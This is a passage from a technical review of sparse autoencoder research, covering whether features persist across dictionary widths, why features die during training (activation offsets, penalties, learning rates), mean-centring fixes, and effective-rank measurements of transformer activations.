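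Three predictions follow. Many features of a small SAE should reappear in every larger one. SAEs trained on different data should share the features that are common in both datasets. A large enough SAE should have both broad features and the narrower ones that belong under them.

Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b, two embedding models that turn a whole text into a single vector. They trained TopK SAEs on about 90 million texts, repeatedly doubling the width from 512 to 131,072 and raising $k$ from 32 to 128 as the width grew. They counted two features as a match if the cosine similarity of their decoder directions was at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

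In the SAEs with 4,096 features, 72.6% of the Gemini features and 69.4% of the Nemotron features had a match in all five larger SAEs. At 32,768 features, the figures fell to 48.5% and 38.9%. Much of the loss may come from training rather than width, because retraining the 32,768-feature Gemini SAE from another random start reproduced only 54.5% of its features. More common features were more likely to persist, as the theory predicts.

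SAEs with 16,384 features shared 26–59% of them when trained on different text datasets. The match rate for principal components had a median of 1% and never exceeded 15%, so similarity between the datasets does not explain the overlap on its own.

For the last prediction, Peng and colleagues looked for features that detected categories in three hierarchies: the first letters of words, the countries and continents of cities, and the taxonomy of living things. On average, the two widest SAEs detected the categories best at every level. Some broad features disappeared as the SAEs got wider, then came back. At a width of 512, one Gemini feature fired on 96% of test words beginning with "ab" and 88% of those beginning with "ap". At 2,048, the best feature for the letter "a" fired on only 24% and 34% of them, because narrower features fired instead. At 131,072, a feature for "a" fired on 95% and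 93%.

Their explanation uses an example with three atoms: "pet", "cat" and "dog". Every cat input contains "pet" and "cat", and every dog input contains "pet" and "dog".

- An SAE with one feature to spend on these inputs learns a direction that is mostly "pet" and fires on both animals.
- With two features, it learns "pet plus cat" and "pet plus dog". No feature now fires on all pets, so the broad one has split.
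- With three, it can learn each atom separately, and the broad feature returns.

The third solution needs two active features per input where the second needs one. However wide an SAE is, if it has no room for the extra active feature, it will keep the combinations, which Peng and colleagues call molecules. In their experiments, the dip in the letter "a" disappeared when the narrower SAEs had the same $k$ (the number of active features per input) as the widest, so too small a $k$ may cause much of the apparent effect of width. They also predict that the Claude 3 Sonnet SAEs had too few active features per input for their size. If so, the 11.7 million active features include many molecules.

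If the atomic theory is right, the number of active features at one width mostly measures how far down the list of atoms the SAE has reached. A low count in a narrow SAE would not indicate whether the layer has spare dimensions. The count would be a lower bound on $M$ if every active feature were a different atom, but molecules can push it above $M$, as in the example of the nine coloured shapes.

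The evidence fits a stable core of common features better than a complete list of atoms. Peng and colleagues do not estimate $M$, and they tested embeddings of whole texts, leaving the residual stream for future work. In simulations built to satisfy the theory, 94–96% of features persisted across widths when matched by when and how strongly they fired. In the real embeddings, 60–66% of the features at width 4,096 persisted, under a looser matching threshold. A poorly chosen $k$ or imperfect training could explain the difference, but the embeddings may also follow the theory only partly.

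### The argument that SAEs find no such set

Leask and colleagues had already asked whether SAEs find "canonical" units, meaning a set that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. They trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with widths from 768 to 98,304. They then added features from a larger SAE, one at a time, to a smaller one. If the reconstruction improved, the feature held information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it got worse, the SAE was representing the same thing twice.

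Features with no close counterpart in the smaller SAE tended to improve it when added to it. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close counterpart among the 768 in the smallest. The other 879 largely represented information that the smaller SAE already captured. Both kinds add to the count of active features, but only the first kind is evidence that a wider dictionary captures something new.

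Leask and colleagues tested whether features could be broken down further by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of the one with 49,152 features. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 features and used about four of them to describe each direction. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people and Germany. Given only descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, against 20% by chance. The parts also resembled the features of a small SAE trained directly on GPT-2.

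These results show that wide SAEs contain many compound features, but they do not show that no atoms exist. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so the Einstein feature may also contain something specific to Einstein. L0 also stayed between 42 and 44 as the SAEs grew from 3,072 to 98,304 features, and under the atomic theory, molecules should persist in those conditions. Peng and colleagues found that the directions for words beginning with "a" became almost perpendicular in their widest SAE, with the median cosine similarity falling from 0.144 to 0.008. But $k$ doubled between the two SAEs they compared, so this does not separate the effect of width from that of sparsity.

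Dorrell's analysis explains why more width may not be enough. Under an L1 penalty, a "labrador" feature that fires only when a "dog" feature fires cannot be part of an optimal solution, unless the two directions are identical. Splitting "dog" into mutually exclusive categories gives a lower loss. This is compatible with the atomic theory because the two results concern different training objectives. A TopK SAE can activate a second feature without penalty as long as $k$ allows it, whereas an L1 penalty grows with every unit of activation. Broad features might therefore return in a wide TopK SAE but not in an L1 SAE of the same width.

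The reconstruction error also shows little sign of a natural stopping point. If a layer consisted of exactly $M$ atoms, the error could fall to zero at width $M$. Gao and colleagues found that the error in their GPT-4 SAEs followed a smooth curve with a floor, which they estimated from a fitted formula at about 20% of the variance for $k=32$ and 18% for $k=128$. The formula can't hold at unlimited width, where perfect reconstruction is possible. Still, over the widths they could train, the remaining error looked more like noise or some other structure than like missing features.

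Leask and colleagues recommend trying several widths and choosing the one that suits the task. They acknowledge that they studied only two language models and no very large SAEs. If they are right, a utilisation rate depends on the SAE's width and sparsity setting as well as on the layer. The rate could still help to compare two layers under identical settings, but "30% of the layer's features are in use" would be meaningless, because the layer would have no fixed number of features.

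### Whether the neurons are already the features

A more radical objection is that the search for a larger dictionary rests on a mistake. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. For example, many researchers used superposition to explain why a well-known neuron in InceptionV1, an older image classifier, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

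Cammarata blames architectural problems and weak tools. After ordinary improvements to the architecture that left model size and training data unchanged, 99–100% of last-layer neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Smaller networks had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, while larger networks had separate neurons for particular kinds. Neurons can evidently split as a network grows, much as features do in a wider SAE.

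Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B, a language model from Alibaba, have one main function, counting strong positive and strong negative activations separately. Cammarata attributes most apparent mixtures to a neuron's function spreading to related cases. For example, one neuron that began by detecting the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". The estimate comes from preliminary audits and depends on how one defines a single function.

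A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), has more systematic evidence from a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the model's expert layers raised its prediction loss by only 2.9%. A second model, given a written description of a neuron, could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons respond to unrelated things.

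*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a pseudonymous reply to both pieces, mainly questions the choice of texts. It calls for tests on gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt, on the grounds that interpretability most needs to explain unexpected behaviour. This is a fair objection to the average figures, because a 2.9% average rise in loss on ordinary text could hide much greater damage on unusual inputs, and random text is an easy comparison.

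Even if most neurons are clean, we still wouldn't know how many concepts a layer holds. An earlier Alignment Forum post, *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, describes several ways a neuron can respond to many things without superposition. For example, a layer might store its concepts in perpendicular directions that don't line up with its neurons. Neurons that respond to many things are therefore weak evidence for superposition, and finding another explanation for them removes that evidence without ruling superposition out. The Goodfire study also concerns neurons inside the model's MLP layers, which process each token's vector separately. Many SAEs, including those for Claude 3 Sonnet, instead take the residual stream as input, and its coordinates are not the MLP neurons.

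If Cammarata is right about a layer, its neurons are already a natural set of units, and the architecture fixes their number. An SAE many times wider would then have to leave features inactive, split those units or combine them. A low utilisation rate would show only that the dictionary was too wide, and finding more active features than neurons would not show that the layer held more concepts than neurons.

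### Reporting a curve instead of a single rate

All of these views make a rate at one width hard to interpret. Sahoo and Junkin trained one SAE for each of their five layers, so they had one point on each of five curves. A better report would show how the number of active features changes with the width. That takes more training but no new methods:

1. **Train several widths.** Double the width each time, starting below the number of dimensions in the layer and ending well above it. Keep the training data, evaluation sample and definition of an active feature the same.
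2. **Repeat the series with a larger L0.** Peng and colleagues' results suggest that too small a $k$ can cause splitting by itself. If the curve changes shape, report both versions.
3. **Train wider SAEs for longer.** Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed for convergence grew roughly as $m^{0.6}$ for GPT-2 Small and $m^{0.65}$ for GPT-4. Each doubling of the width therefore needs about half as many tokens again.
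4. **Match features between neighbouring widths.** Report how many features in the wider SAE have a close counterpart in the narrower one. This helps to separate new features from finer versions of old ones.

If $A_1$ features are active at width $m_1$ and $A_2$ at width $m_2$, the slope between the two points on logarithmic axes is

$$s = \frac{\ln(A_2/A_1)}{\ln(m_2/m_1)}$$

A slope of 1 means the active count grows in proportion to the width $m$, so the utilisation rate stays the same. The dictionary may still be too narrow to reveal any limit in the layer. With a slope $s$ between 0 and 1, as in the Claude 3 Sonnet SAEs, the count rises while the rate falls as $m^{s-1}$. A researcher can then make the rate almost as low as they like by choosing a wider dictionary.

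A slope near 0 is more interesting, because the count no longer grows with dictionary width. Poor training or a sample too small to catch rare features can also flatten the curve, so the plateau should persist with longer training and a larger sample. If it moves when L0 changes, it depends on the sparsity setting as well as on the layer. A plateau that stays at the same level through all these changes would be good evidence that this kind of SAE finds a limited number of features in the layer on this kind of data. Judging whether that number is small for the layer requires a comparison with the layer's number of dimensions or with another layer.

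## Finding features that died because of how the autoencoder was trained

A feature can die during training for reasons unrelated to what the layer contains. When Gao and colleagues trained SAEs with about two million features on GPT-2 Small, up to 90% of the features ended up dead. Two changes to the training method eliminated almost all the dead features without changing the layer or the dictionary width, so a utilisation rate of 10% would have been a result of the training method rather than the layer.

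### Why a silent feature stays silent

After each batch of inputs, training adjusts each parameter in the direction that would have lowered the loss. The size of the adjustment depends on the parameter's gradient, which is how much the loss changes when the parameter changes. A parameter with a gradient of zero does not change.

Let $u_i = w_i \cdot x + b_i$ be the pre-activation of feature $i$, the value that the encoder computes before ReLU or TopK sets some values to zero. Here $w_i$ is row $i$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $b_i$ is the feature's own bias. In a ReLU SAE, the reconstruction error on one input has these gradients:

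$$\frac{\partial \lVert x-\hat x\rVert_2^2}{\partial v_i} = -2\,z_i\,(x-\hat x), \qquad \frac{\partial \lVert x-\hat x\rVert_2^2}{\partial w_i} = \begin{cases} -2\,\big(v_i\cdot(x-\hat x)\big)\,x & \text{if } u_i>0\\ 0 & \text{if } u_i<0\end{cases}$$

When $u_i$ is negative, $z_i$ is zero and both gradients vanish, so training does not move the feature even if it points in the direction that the reconstruction lacks. TopK can cause the same failure when $u_i$ is positive, because it sets $z_i$ to zero if $k$ other features have larger pre-activations.

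Training still corrects a rare feature whenever it fires, even if that is on only one token in a million. A feature that does not fire at all gets no corrections, although changes elsewhere in the SAE may make it start firing.

### Bringing dead features back

The simplest remedy is resampling, in which the researcher periodically gives dead features new weights during training that point towards whatever the SAE reconstructs worst. Gao and colleagues did this four times while training ReLU SAEs for comparison.

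Jermyn and Templeton described an alternative called ghost gradients in the January issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). It adds a second calculation to each training step:

1. Run the SAE as usual and record the error, $e = x - \hat x$.
2. Run it again using only the dead features, with an exponential function in place of ReLU. A feature counts as dead if it has not fired for two million tokens.
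3. Scale the output to half the length of $e$.
4. Measure the squared distance between this output and $e$, scale it to match the ordinary reconstruction loss, and add it to the total.

The exponential is positive and increasing everywhere, so even a feature with a negative pre-activation gets a gradient. The scaled output is smaller in norm than the error it has to match, so training tends to enlarge it by raising the dead features' pre-activations.

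Ghost gradients left very few dead features in Jermyn and Templeton's SAEs but required roughly twice as much compute. The February issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) reported that the method made little difference on larger models. The team had also found a bug that treated every feature as dead at the start of training, and fixing it made the results slightly worse. The April issue (2024) reported that the team had stopped using both resampling and ghost gradients because fewer than 1% of features were now dead after training. Its new method started each feature's encoder and decoder in the same direction and raised the sparsity penalty gradually from zero, among other changes that the team had not tested individually. About 65% of features were still dead in the widest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet, so a method that prevents dead features at one width may not do so at another.

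AuxK, the auxiliary loss that Gao and colleagues introduced, is a cheaper relative of ghost gradients. It flags features that have not fired for about 10 million tokens, takes the 512 or so with the largest pre-activations, and uses them to build an approximation $\hat e$ of the error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x-\hat x\rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\lVert e-\hat e\rVert_2^2$$

The AuxK loss usually has a coefficient $\alpha$ of $1/32$, and computing it adds about 10% to the training compute. It was one of the two changes that reduced the number of dead features in the GPT-2 dictionary. The other was to initialise the encoder directions parallel to the decoder directions, as Anthropic also did.

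AuxK can take a long time to revive dead features. MacMillan and Ouellette used it for their weather SAEs and found that dictionaries with a small $k$ needed far more data before their dead features revived, especially when the dictionaries were wide. Some of the sparsest never reached full utilisation. Stopping training sooner would have produced lower measured utilisation rates for the same layer.

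A small $k$ can also produce dead features on artificial data. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found more of them at an L0 of 15 than at higher settings, even with an auxiliary loss. These features fired occasionally over a million samples, but too rarely to count as alive. The data were the same at every setting, so the extra dead features came from the SAE. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that training settled into a poor solution that small corrections could not improve.

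Newer methods try to prevent features from dying. In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) require each feature's encoder direction $w_i$ and decoder direction $v_i$ to satisfy $w_i \cdot v_i = 1$. The encoder therefore gives a value of one, before any bias, when the input is $v_i$. In ordinary SAEs, this product is close to one for many features but close to zero for a substantial minority. About 20% of features were dead in their ordinary ReLU SAEs with 4,096 features. With the constraint, almost none were, so the utilisation rate rose from about 80% to nearly 100% on the same layer. Reconstructions also improved at similar values of L0.

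### Features that are dead before training starts

The same training method can leave few dead features in one network and many in another, and these remedies do not explain why. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs with the same settings on models of language, images, proteins and DNA. Almost no features were dead on GPT-2, but more than 70% were dead on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules.

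They traced much of the difference to coordinates of the activation vector that have a large and almost constant value on every input. Suppose one coordinate is always about 1,000, while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. If a feature has a weight of $-0.01$ on the large coordinate, that coordinate contributes $-10$ to its pre-activation on every input. The other coordinates together typically contribute about 1 in either direction, so the feature never fires, whatever the input contains. A feature with a weight of $+0.01$ gets a contribution of $+10$ instead, so it fires on every input regardless of content.

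In general, let $\mu$ be the mean activation vector. With the biases at zero, as they are when training begins, the pre-activation splits into two parts:

$$u_i = \underbrace{w_i\cdot\mu}_{\text{shift}} + \underbrace{w_i\cdot(x-\mu)}_{\text{signal}}$$

The shift is the same for every input, and only the signal varies. Simon and colleagues measure their relative size by the outlier severity, $\gamma$, which has no connection with the constant $\gamma$ in the theory of atomic features:

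$$\gamma = \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\lVert\sigma\rVert}, \qquad \lVert\sigma\rVert = \sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{d}\sigma_j^2}$$

Here $\sigma_j$ is the standard deviation of coordinate $j$. A layer with $\gamma = 8$ has a mean vector eight times as long as the typical variation around it.

### Deriving the death rate from γ

Before training, each $w_i$ is a unit vector in a random direction, so its dot product with any fixed vector $y$ is approximately normal, with mean zero and standard deviation $\lVert y\rVert/\sqrt d$. The shifts therefore have a standard deviation of $\lVert\mu\rVert/\sqrt d$ across features, and a feature's signal typically has a standard deviation of $\lVert\sigma\rVert/\sqrt d$ across inputs.

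A feature with a negative shift can still fire if its signal is large enough on at least one input. Let $\Phi$ be the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so that $\Phi(t)$ is the probability of a value below $t$. Among $N$ inputs, we expect one signal to exceed $C$ standard deviations, where

$$C = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)$$

For 100,000 inputs, $C$ is 4.26. Simon and colleagues treat a feature as "dead by ReLU" if its shift is more than $C$ signal deviations below zero. The share of features with such a shift is

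$$P(\text{dead by ReLU}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{-C\,\lVert\sigma\rVert/\sqrt d}{\lVert\mu\rVert/\sqrt d}\right) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right)$$

The number of dimensions cancels out, so the same formula applies to small and large layers.

In a TopK SAE, a feature has to reach the $k$ largest pre-activations, which is harder than exceeding zero. When $\gamma$ is large, the shifts differ so much between features that the signals hardly affect the ranking, and nearly the same $k$ features come out on top for every input. The value to beat is roughly the shift that only $k$ of the $m$ features exceed, which is $t_k\lVert\mu\rVert/\sqrt d$ with $t_k = \Phi^{-1}(1-k/m)$. A feature is "dead by TopK" if even its largest likely signal leaves it below that value:

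$$P(\text{dead by TopK}) \approx \Phi\!\left(t_k-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right)$$

With $k=64$ and $m=8{,}192$, $t_k = 2.42$, and with $\gamma = 8$, $C/\gamma$ is 0.53. The share of features that never rise above zero is then $\Phi(-0.53)$, or 30%. The share that never reach the top 64 is $\Phi(1.89)$, or 97%, so only about 240 of the 8,192 features would ever fire. The 97% includes the 30%, because the threshold for reaching the top 64 is above zero.

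| γ | Never above zero | Never in the top 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 3% |
| 3 | 8% | 84% |
| 8 | 30% | 97% |
| 15 | 39% | 98% |
| Very large | 50% | 99.2% |

The 3% figure is a rough estimate because the TopK formula is accurate only when $\gamma$ is above about 3. The ReLU share cannot exceed one half, because a random direction is as likely to point away from the mean as toward it.

Increasing the sample to a million inputs raises $C$ to 4.75 but lowers the ReLU share at $\gamma=8$ only from 30% to 28%. By contrast, many rare features would turn up in a sample ten times as large.

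### How well the formula fits

Simon and colleagues first tested the formula on artificial activations. As they increased a constant offset in one coordinate, the number of dead features rose at every step. They then held the offset fixed and changed the variation around it. The death rates followed the same curves, which shows that they depend on the ratio of the offset to the variation rather than the offset alone.

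They then measured untrained SAEs on 454 layers from 19 models. The rank correlation between $\gamma$ and the share of dead features was 0.82 for death by ReLU and 0.89 for death by TopK, where 1 means that both rank the layers identically. The formula has no adjustable constants, so they could not have tuned it to fit. But many of the layers come from the same few models, so they are not 454 independent tests.

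Some layers had fewer dead features than the formula predicts. The derivation assumes normally distributed signals, but real signals can have more extreme values. In one layer of ESM3, a protein model, the largest signal was typically about 8 standard deviations instead of the expected 4.3, enough to activate features that would be dead according to the formula. Simon and colleagues therefore recommend treating the formula's prediction for death by ReLU as an upper bound.

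Scaling a token's activation vector does not change which features rank highest on it. But if a few tokens have very long vectors, they inflate $\lVert\sigma\rVert$ more than $\lVert\mu\rVert$ and make $\gamma$ look too small. Simon and colleagues therefore normalise each token's vector before calculating $\gamma$. Without this step, the layers of DINOv3-7B, a large image model, showed the opposite pattern, with a correlation of $-0.61$ between $\gamma$ and the death rate.

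All these rates apply before training. Even on one layer of GPT-2, a third of the features in an untrained SAE were dead. Yet Simon and colleagues trained SAEs with no dead features on every language model they tried, so the rate after training also depends on how quickly dead features recover.

### Why training often fails to remove the offset

The SAEs in these experiments subtract a learned vector $b$ from the input before encoding it and add $b$ back after decoding. If $b$ equalled $\mu$, every shift would disappear. Training moves $b$ toward $\mu$, but slowly.

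Simon and colleagues followed the process on artificial data with $\gamma=20$. Most features that were dead under TopK revived within about 200,000 training steps. The features with the largest shifts at first dominated every input, but as training reduced their activations, others could enter the top $k$. This also happened when the researchers held $b$ fixed.

Features that were dead by ReLU recovered much more slowly, and with $b$ fixed they never recovered. With $\gamma$ at 5 or below, $b$ moved about 99% of the way to the mean within 200,000 steps. At $\gamma = 20$, it had moved only about 90% of the way after two million steps. At 30 or above, it moved 50–70% of the way, and 75–90% of the dictionary was still dead.

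The delay has two causes. The gradient of an encoder weight is multiplied by the input, which is huge in the offset coordinates, while the gradient of a bias is not, so the active features learn to reproduce the mean long before $b$ does. Once they have, little error remains to push $b$ further. When Simon and colleagues froze everything except $b$, it reached 99% of the mean in about 120,000 steps, whereas in normal training it had reached only 87% after a million.

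Recovery also depends on the absolute size of the mean, which $\gamma$ does not measure. One ESM3 layer and the AlphaFold3 layer both had a $\gamma$ of about 15 and started with about 98% of features dead, but the mean vector was about 160 times as long in AlphaFold3. After the same amount of training, 83% of features were dead on the ESM3 layer and still 98% on the AlphaFold3 layer.

This also explains why AuxK helps only up to a point. Its calculation includes a ReLU, so it helps features that are positive but outside the top $k$, while features with a negative pre-activation get no gradient. As the dominant features shrink, some of the others fall below zero and become dead by ReLU. At $\gamma=20$, these new deaths cancelled about half of the revivals. AuxK largely prevents them when $\gamma$ is between about 10 and 20. When $\gamma$ is 30 or above, most features that are dead by ReLU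 were dead from the beginning, and AuxK cannot revive them.

Ghost gradients send a signal to features with negative pre-activations, but Simon and colleagues suspect it is too weak when the offset is large. The slope of the exponential is only 0.00005 at a pre-activation of $-10$.

### Starting the bias at the mean

A simple fix is to set $b$ to the mean before training, which is equivalent to subtracting the mean from every activation vector. This mean-centring cut the share of features that were dead at initialisation from 83% to almost zero on ESM3, and from 98% to less than 5% on AlphaFold3. After training on ESM3's layer 24, where $\gamma$ is about 8, roughly 75% of features were dead with the ordinary method, 25% with AuxK and almost none with centring. Among the models' middle layers, centring clearly failed only on those of Evo1, a DNA model with extremely low-rank activations.

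The average can be a poor centre because a few tokens with very long vectors can pull it away from the rest. On one layer of ModernBERT, a recent language model, 55% of features were dead at initialisation without centring and 89% after centring on the average. Centring on the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors, reduced this to zero. Simon and colleagues estimate the median from just 500 tokens.

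The revived features were also useful. Simon and colleagues looked for 187 known biological concepts, such as types of site within a protein, in the same ESM3 layer. They counted a concept as captured if at least one feature predicted it with an F1 score above 0.7. The F1 score, which has a maximum of 1, combines the share of a feature's detections that are correct with the share of true cases it finds.

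| Dictionary width | Concepts without centring | Concepts with centring |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 61 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 69 | 121 |
| 8,192 | 73 | 127 |

An uncentred dictionary of 2,048 features captured 61 concepts. Widening it to 8,192 features raised the count to 73, while centring it at the original width raised the count to 100, so the layer already contained information that the uncentred dictionaries missed.

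This comparison covers one layer of one model, and the researchers chose concepts already known to be fairly easy to find in a related model. Centring also helped on artificial data. With $\gamma=40$, the average cosine similarity between each ground-truth feature and the closest learned one was 0.97 with centring and 0.38 without.

Fewer dead features don't guarantee a better dictionary, though. When Simon and colleagues rescaled each ESM3 activation vector to a standard length instead of centring it, only about 20% of the SAE's features were dead, but it captured fewer concepts than the ordinary SAE.

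### An offset is not redundancy

Adding the same vector to every activation vector can leave most of an SAE's features inactive, even though it changes none of the differences between activations. The rank of the variation, the correlations between neurons, and the concepts the layer distinguishes all stay the same.

In the artificial data, each vector combined five of 100 ground-truth features in a space of 50 dimensions, so the layer was in superposition. Most of the dictionary was still dead at a high $\gamma$, so taking the low utilisation rate as a sign of spare dimensions would have been wrong.

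The same problem could affect Sahoo and Junkin's results. If they trained each SAE on their 500 images for at most ten passes, it received no more than 5,000 training steps, even with one image per batch. Simon and colleagues' features needed hundreds of thousands of steps to recover from a large offset. Simon and colleagues found many dead features in several image models, but they did not test the Qwen2-VL encoder, whose $\gamma$ may be low.

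However, an offset is unlikely to fully explain a utilisation rate of 10–30%. Sahoo and Junkin used an L1 penalty rather than TopK, and an offset alone leaves at most about half of a ReLU SAE's features dead at initialisation. Something else, such as the penalty, the small sample or a real limit in the layer, would have to account for the rest.

### Penalties and learning rates

An L1 penalty can kill features that were active at the start of training. Simon and colleagues trained centred ReLU SAEs on one layer of Stable Diffusion 3.5, an image generator. No features were initially dead because of an offset, but about 80% died during training with the strongest penalty, $\lambda=0.1$. A feature whose direction is not yet useful does little to improve the reconstruction, while the penalty pushes its activation down every time it fires.

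Training can damage features without killing them. In a replication of early Anthropic work, summarised on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Neel Nanda found no dead features. But more than half of the features fired on fewer than one token in 10,000, and their encoders nearly all pointed the same way. On one input, 95% of these rare features fired together. Anthropic's February update explains them as features that the L1 penalty had suppressed before they found a useful direction. On a large enough sample, that SAE would have a utilisation rate of 100%, even though most of its features contributed almost nothing.

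The learning rate, which sets the size of each correction, also affects how many features die. If it is too high, a feature can overshoot early in training and never fire again. Simon and colleagues are inconsistent about the size of this effect. They write that the learning rate alone could push the share of dead features above 90% on artificial data, with or without centring, but they also report that centred SAEs stayed below 6% at every learning rate they tried. In both accounts, the share of dead features in an uncentred SAE can depend heavily on the learning rate.

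Adam, the usual training algorithm, can add to the problem because it bases each correction partly on a running average of past gradients. After a feature has been silent for a long time, that average is out of date. If the feature then fires briefly, the next correction may be far too large and silence it again. A variant called SparseAdam avoids this by updating the averages only for features that have a gradient.

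Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (January 2025) recommends setting each feature's initial bias so that the feature fires on a fraction $10{,}000/m$ of inputs, where $m$ is the number of features in the dictionary. For a million features, this is 1%. Setting the bias this way compensates for any shift from the mean. The method also adds a small penalty for features that stay below their firing threshold, so that silent features keep receiving a gradient.

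### Checks before interpreting a low rate

The first two checks are cheap, and the last two require training the SAE again.

1. **Calculate γ for each layer.** Normalise the token vectors first. A value below 1 makes an offset an unlikely cause of ReLU deaths. A high value is a warning but not proof, since training may have repaired the damage.
2. **Measure how close silent features come to firing.** Record each one's largest pre-activation over the sample. A feature that stays far below its threshold is probably stuck, while one that comes close may respond to something rare.
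3. **Plot the dead count from step zero.** Run the untrained SAE on the evaluation sample and repeat the count during training. Many dead features at the start suggest an offset or low-rank activations. If they appear later, the learning rate or sparsity penalty is a more likely cause. A count that is still falling at the end means that training stopped too early.
4. **Retrain with the bias at the geometric median.** If the utilisation rate rises sharply at the same L0, the offset was responsible for much of the silence. It is important to check L0, because an SAE can also revive its features by giving up sparsity. On AlphaFold3, centred JumpReLU SAEs had no dead features, but more than 640 were active on each input instead of the intended 64.
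5. **Vary the training method.** Try a lower learning rate, a longer run and AuxK with parallel starting directions. For an SAE with an L1 penalty, raise the penalty gradually and also try a weaker one, reporting L0 each time. If the rate changes substantially at a similar L0, publish the range and don't treat any single value as a property of the layer.

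## Checking whether the activations are low-rank

A layer with low-rank activations has unused dimensions, and SAEs trained on it tend to have many dead features. This is the strongest case for reading a low utilisation rate as redundancy. An offset also produces dead features, but those don't indicate how much of the layer is in use.

### Effective rank

The ordinary rank of a set of activation vectors is the number of dimensions they span. It is not much use here because slight noise in every direction gives full rank. In *The Effective Rank*, Roy and Vetterli (2007) proposed a version that depends on how evenly the variation is spread across directions.

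Put the activation vectors in the rows of a matrix, subtract the mean vector from every row, and compute the singular values $s_1 \ge s_2 \ge \dots \ge s_d$. Each one is proportional to the standard deviation of the activations along one principal component. Then

$$p_k = \frac{s_k}{\sum_j s_j}, \qquad \text{effective rank} = \exp\left(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\right)$$

This is the same entropy formula as the effective number of features, applied to directions of variation instead of features.

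With singular values (1, 1, 1, 1), every share is one quarter, the entropy is $\ln 4$ and the effective rank is 4. With (10, 1, 1, 1), one share is 10/13 and the other three are 1/13 each. The large share adds 0.202 to the entropy and each small one adds 0.197, for a total of 0.794, so the effective rank is $e^{0.794} \approx 2.2$. The ordinary rank is 4 in both cases. Roy and Vetterli prove that the effective rank is at least 1 and at most the ordinary rank, and that it equals the ordinary rank only when all the nonzero singular values are the same. Rotating the vectors, or multiplying them all by the same number, doesn't change the effective rank.

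Some researchers use the variances along the components, which are proportional to the squares of the singular values. For the second example these are 100, 1, 1 and 1, and the effective rank is 1.2 instead of 2.2. Effective ranks from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

### The case for attention outputs

Each block of a typical language model has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP part. Both add their outputs to the residual stream. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) measured the effective rank of both outputs and of the residual stream in GPT-2, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B. Attention outputs had an effective rank of about 60% of the available dimensions, against about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. The measurement is very stable. Five separate samples of 10 million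 tokens from the middle layer of Llama gave an average of 2,523 out of 4,096 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 0.4.

Directions with little variation could still matter to the model, so Wang and colleagues also tested removing them. They kept only the strongest components of the attention output in Llama's middle layer and measured how well the model predicted the next token. With 39.1% of the dimensions, or about 1,600, the model recovered more than 99% of the performance it lost when they deleted the attention output. The same recovery took 95.3% of the dimensions for the MLP output and 96.9% for the residual stream. This test gives direct evidence of spare dimensions without using an SAE.

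The 32 attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B have 128 dimensions each, so together they could fill all 4,096 dimensions. Wang and colleagues plausibly suggest that they fill fewer because the heads' outputs overlap. The researchers also found that the matrix that combines the heads compresses the result into still fewer directions.

The attention output sometimes has a higher effective rank than the residual stream. In the middle layer of Qwen3 8B, the attention output had an effective rank of 2,410 on code from GitHub, while the residual stream had 2,000. On Chinese text, the residual stream's effective rank was 3,140. So effective rank, like a utilisation rate, depends on the data as well as the layer.

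To relate rank to dead features, Wang and colleagues used SAEs from *Llama Scope* (2024), a public collection covering every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The SAEs they compared all had 32,768 features and an L0 of 50. Sites with a lower effective rank had more dead features, meaning features that never fired on 10 million tokens. These lower-rank sites were the attention outputs of every layer and the MLP outputs of the last two layers.

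They then trained SAEs of their own at three layers. The table shows the share of dead features at a width of 32,768.

| Activations | Effective rank | L0 = 32 | L0 = 64 | L0 = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 7 attention | 2,351 | 90.3% | 75.7% | 57.0% |
| Layer 15 attention | 2,506 | 79.9% | 54.7% | 25.6% |
| Layer 23 attention | 2,654 | 70.5% | 56.7% | 39.0% |
| Layer 15 residual stream | 3,611 | 45.7% | 8.0% | 0.1% |
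| Layer 23 residual stream | 3,634 | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Layer 7 residual stream | 3,664 | 6.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

In every column, each attention output has more dead features than any of the residual streams, so the dead rates in a single column are enough to pick out the three low-rank sites. No work in this literature has done more than this with a utilisation rate.

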